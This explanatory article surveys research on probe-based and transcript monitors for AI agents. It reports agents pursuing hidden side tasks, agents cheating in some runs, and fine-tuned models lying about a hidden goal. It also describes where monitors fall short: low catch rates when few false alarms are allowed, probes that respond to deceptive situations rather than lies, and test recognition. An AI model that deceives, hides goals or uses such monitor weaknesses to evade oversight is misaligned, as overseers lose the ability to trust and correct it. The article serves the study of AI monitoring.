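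Those 18 errors may be the ones most worth catching, because users have good reason to trust the model on easy questions. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the detector gives all 900 answers the same score and would have to flag all of them to catch even one of these errors.

Checking the flagged answers can still be a sensible use of reviewers' time, because 40% of them are wrong, compared with 5.8% of a random sample. But reviewers need to know that a flag means the model often gets this question wrong, not that anything in this answer looked wrong.

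The wording of a score affects how reviewers interpret it. A score of 70% may be a good estimate of how often the model gets a question right, but a reviewer who sees the answer York labelled "70% likely to be correct" could easily take the score as support for York. If the model then answers Glasgow to the same question, the label will again be 70%, although the two cities can't both have a 70% chance of being right. "The model answers this question correctly about 70% of the time" would be harder to misread.

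A reviewer could also count the same evidence twice. If they already doubt an answer because the question is obscure, they may treat a low detector score as independent confirmation, when the score reflects only that obscurity.

### From wrong answers to misconduct

The distinction also applies to agents, which are models that use tools to act over many steps. If an agent cheats in five of 25 runs of the same task, its 20% cheating rate describes how the model behaves in that situation and can inform the decision to deploy it there. However, a monitor watching one run must decide whether the latest action is part of the cheating.

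In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested probes as monitors of this kind. They trained the probes on 152,980 transcripts labelled by whether the model had stated something it believed to be false. They then gave agents an ordinary task and, in some episodes, a hidden side task. After each step they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

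Every step from the start of the side task onwards counted as misconduct. The comparison steps came from honest episodes and from the misconduct episodes before the side task began. These earlier steps matter because a probe that only recognized the hidden instruction would flag them too. With the largest Qwen model, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the comparison steps, one probe caught 73% of the misconduct steps. The same Qwen model caught 30% when it read transcripts of its own actions.

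For these figures, the probe had to detect that misconduct had started, not that the latest step was part of it. Every step after the side task began counted as misconduct, even a harmless one, and the inserted question covered the whole episode. The text monitors could not see the system prompt containing the hidden task, whereas the agent's hidden states can reflect it.

Later steps are also more likely to fall after the start of a side task, so a score that only counted steps might beat chance within an episode. Such a baseline can be hard to beat. In the agent survey by Lin and colleagues, which covers tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number did.

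Hollinsworth and colleagues came closer to comparing answers to the same question. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, added a hint that pointed either to that answer or to a different one, and collected one honest and one dishonest answer to each question. For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, their most flexible probe separated honest from dishonest answers almost perfectly. Question difficulty can't explain this, but the hints differed, so the probe may have responded to the conflict between the hint and what the model believed.

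In another test, two fine-tuned versions of a model both denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. A probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. A monitor that reads only the transcript could not do this, because the transcripts had the same structure and the same denials.

### Deceptive situations and deceptive acts

Researchers often train deception probes by instructing a model to be honest in some examples and to deceive in others. They label each example by its instruction, not by whether the model lied. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that such pairs capture deceptive intent rather than the content of what the model says. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance. They also note that these probes raise false alarms on responses that are not deceptive.

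Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, worked out when data of this kind can separate the two explanations. If a model lies at rate d₁ under the honest instruction and d₂ under the deceptive one, and both are equally common, the instruction label matches the lying label in a fraction

½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

of examples where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. A model that always obeys has d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 1, so the labels are identical and no test on the same data can show which one the probe learned. Llama 3.1 8B lied 11.8% of the time under one instruction and 68.8% under the other, which gives a match of 78.5%.

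Jayabahu then inserted responses that made no claim, so no example contained a lie. Probes still distinguished the two instructions, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.95 on new episodes and new wordings. Another test used only the deceptive instruction and compared trials where the model lied with trials where it did not. Only two of five wordings produced enough trials of both kinds. The AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080, so one probe was slightly better than chance and the other ranked most pairs in the wrong order.

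These results come from a simple game with one-token answers, in which a model should tell a secret value to an ally and the opposite to a rival. The problem also occurs outside games. Jayabahu quotes an earlier study in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their deception probe partly responded to whether a scenario was related to deception.

The game also suggests a remedy, which is to train the probe on conversations with both allies and rivals. For a model that always lied to rivals, a probe trained to read the secret value only from conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000, but it also had about twice as much training data, which may explain part of the improvement. The method needs labelled examples of deception, which an overseer may not have for a model that nobody has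 caught deceiving.

A probe might also learn other ways that test scenarios can differ from ordinary use. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), a probe that separates test-like prompts from realistic ones classified most deception datasets as test-like. In some datasets, scripted conversations with deceptive actions tended to look more like tests than the honest versions did. A deception probe trained on such data could partly be recognizing tests.

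A detector of deceptive situations can help decide which sessions to watch closely, just as p(x) helps decide which questions to hand to a stronger model. Problems arise when someone treats the detector's score as evidence that the agent did something wrong.

### False alarms and the case for internal monitors

Misconduct should be rare in deployment, so even a monitor with a low false-positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. If one step in 1,000 is misconduct and a monitor catches 73% of it while flagging 1% of innocent steps, about 7% of its alarms will be correct. The largest Qwen model took about 31 steps per episode. If false alarms were independent, 27% of honest episodes of that length would contain at least one false alarm. They probably cluster, which would lower the figure. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments.

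A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most deceptive runs when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), researchers replayed the actions of Gemini agents through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on the second model's hidden states. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed 1%. Honest behaviour under the benchmark's pressure might trigger more false alarms than neutral turns do.

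Interest in white-box monitors is growing despite these problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team considers these monitors more urgent. The team expects that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.
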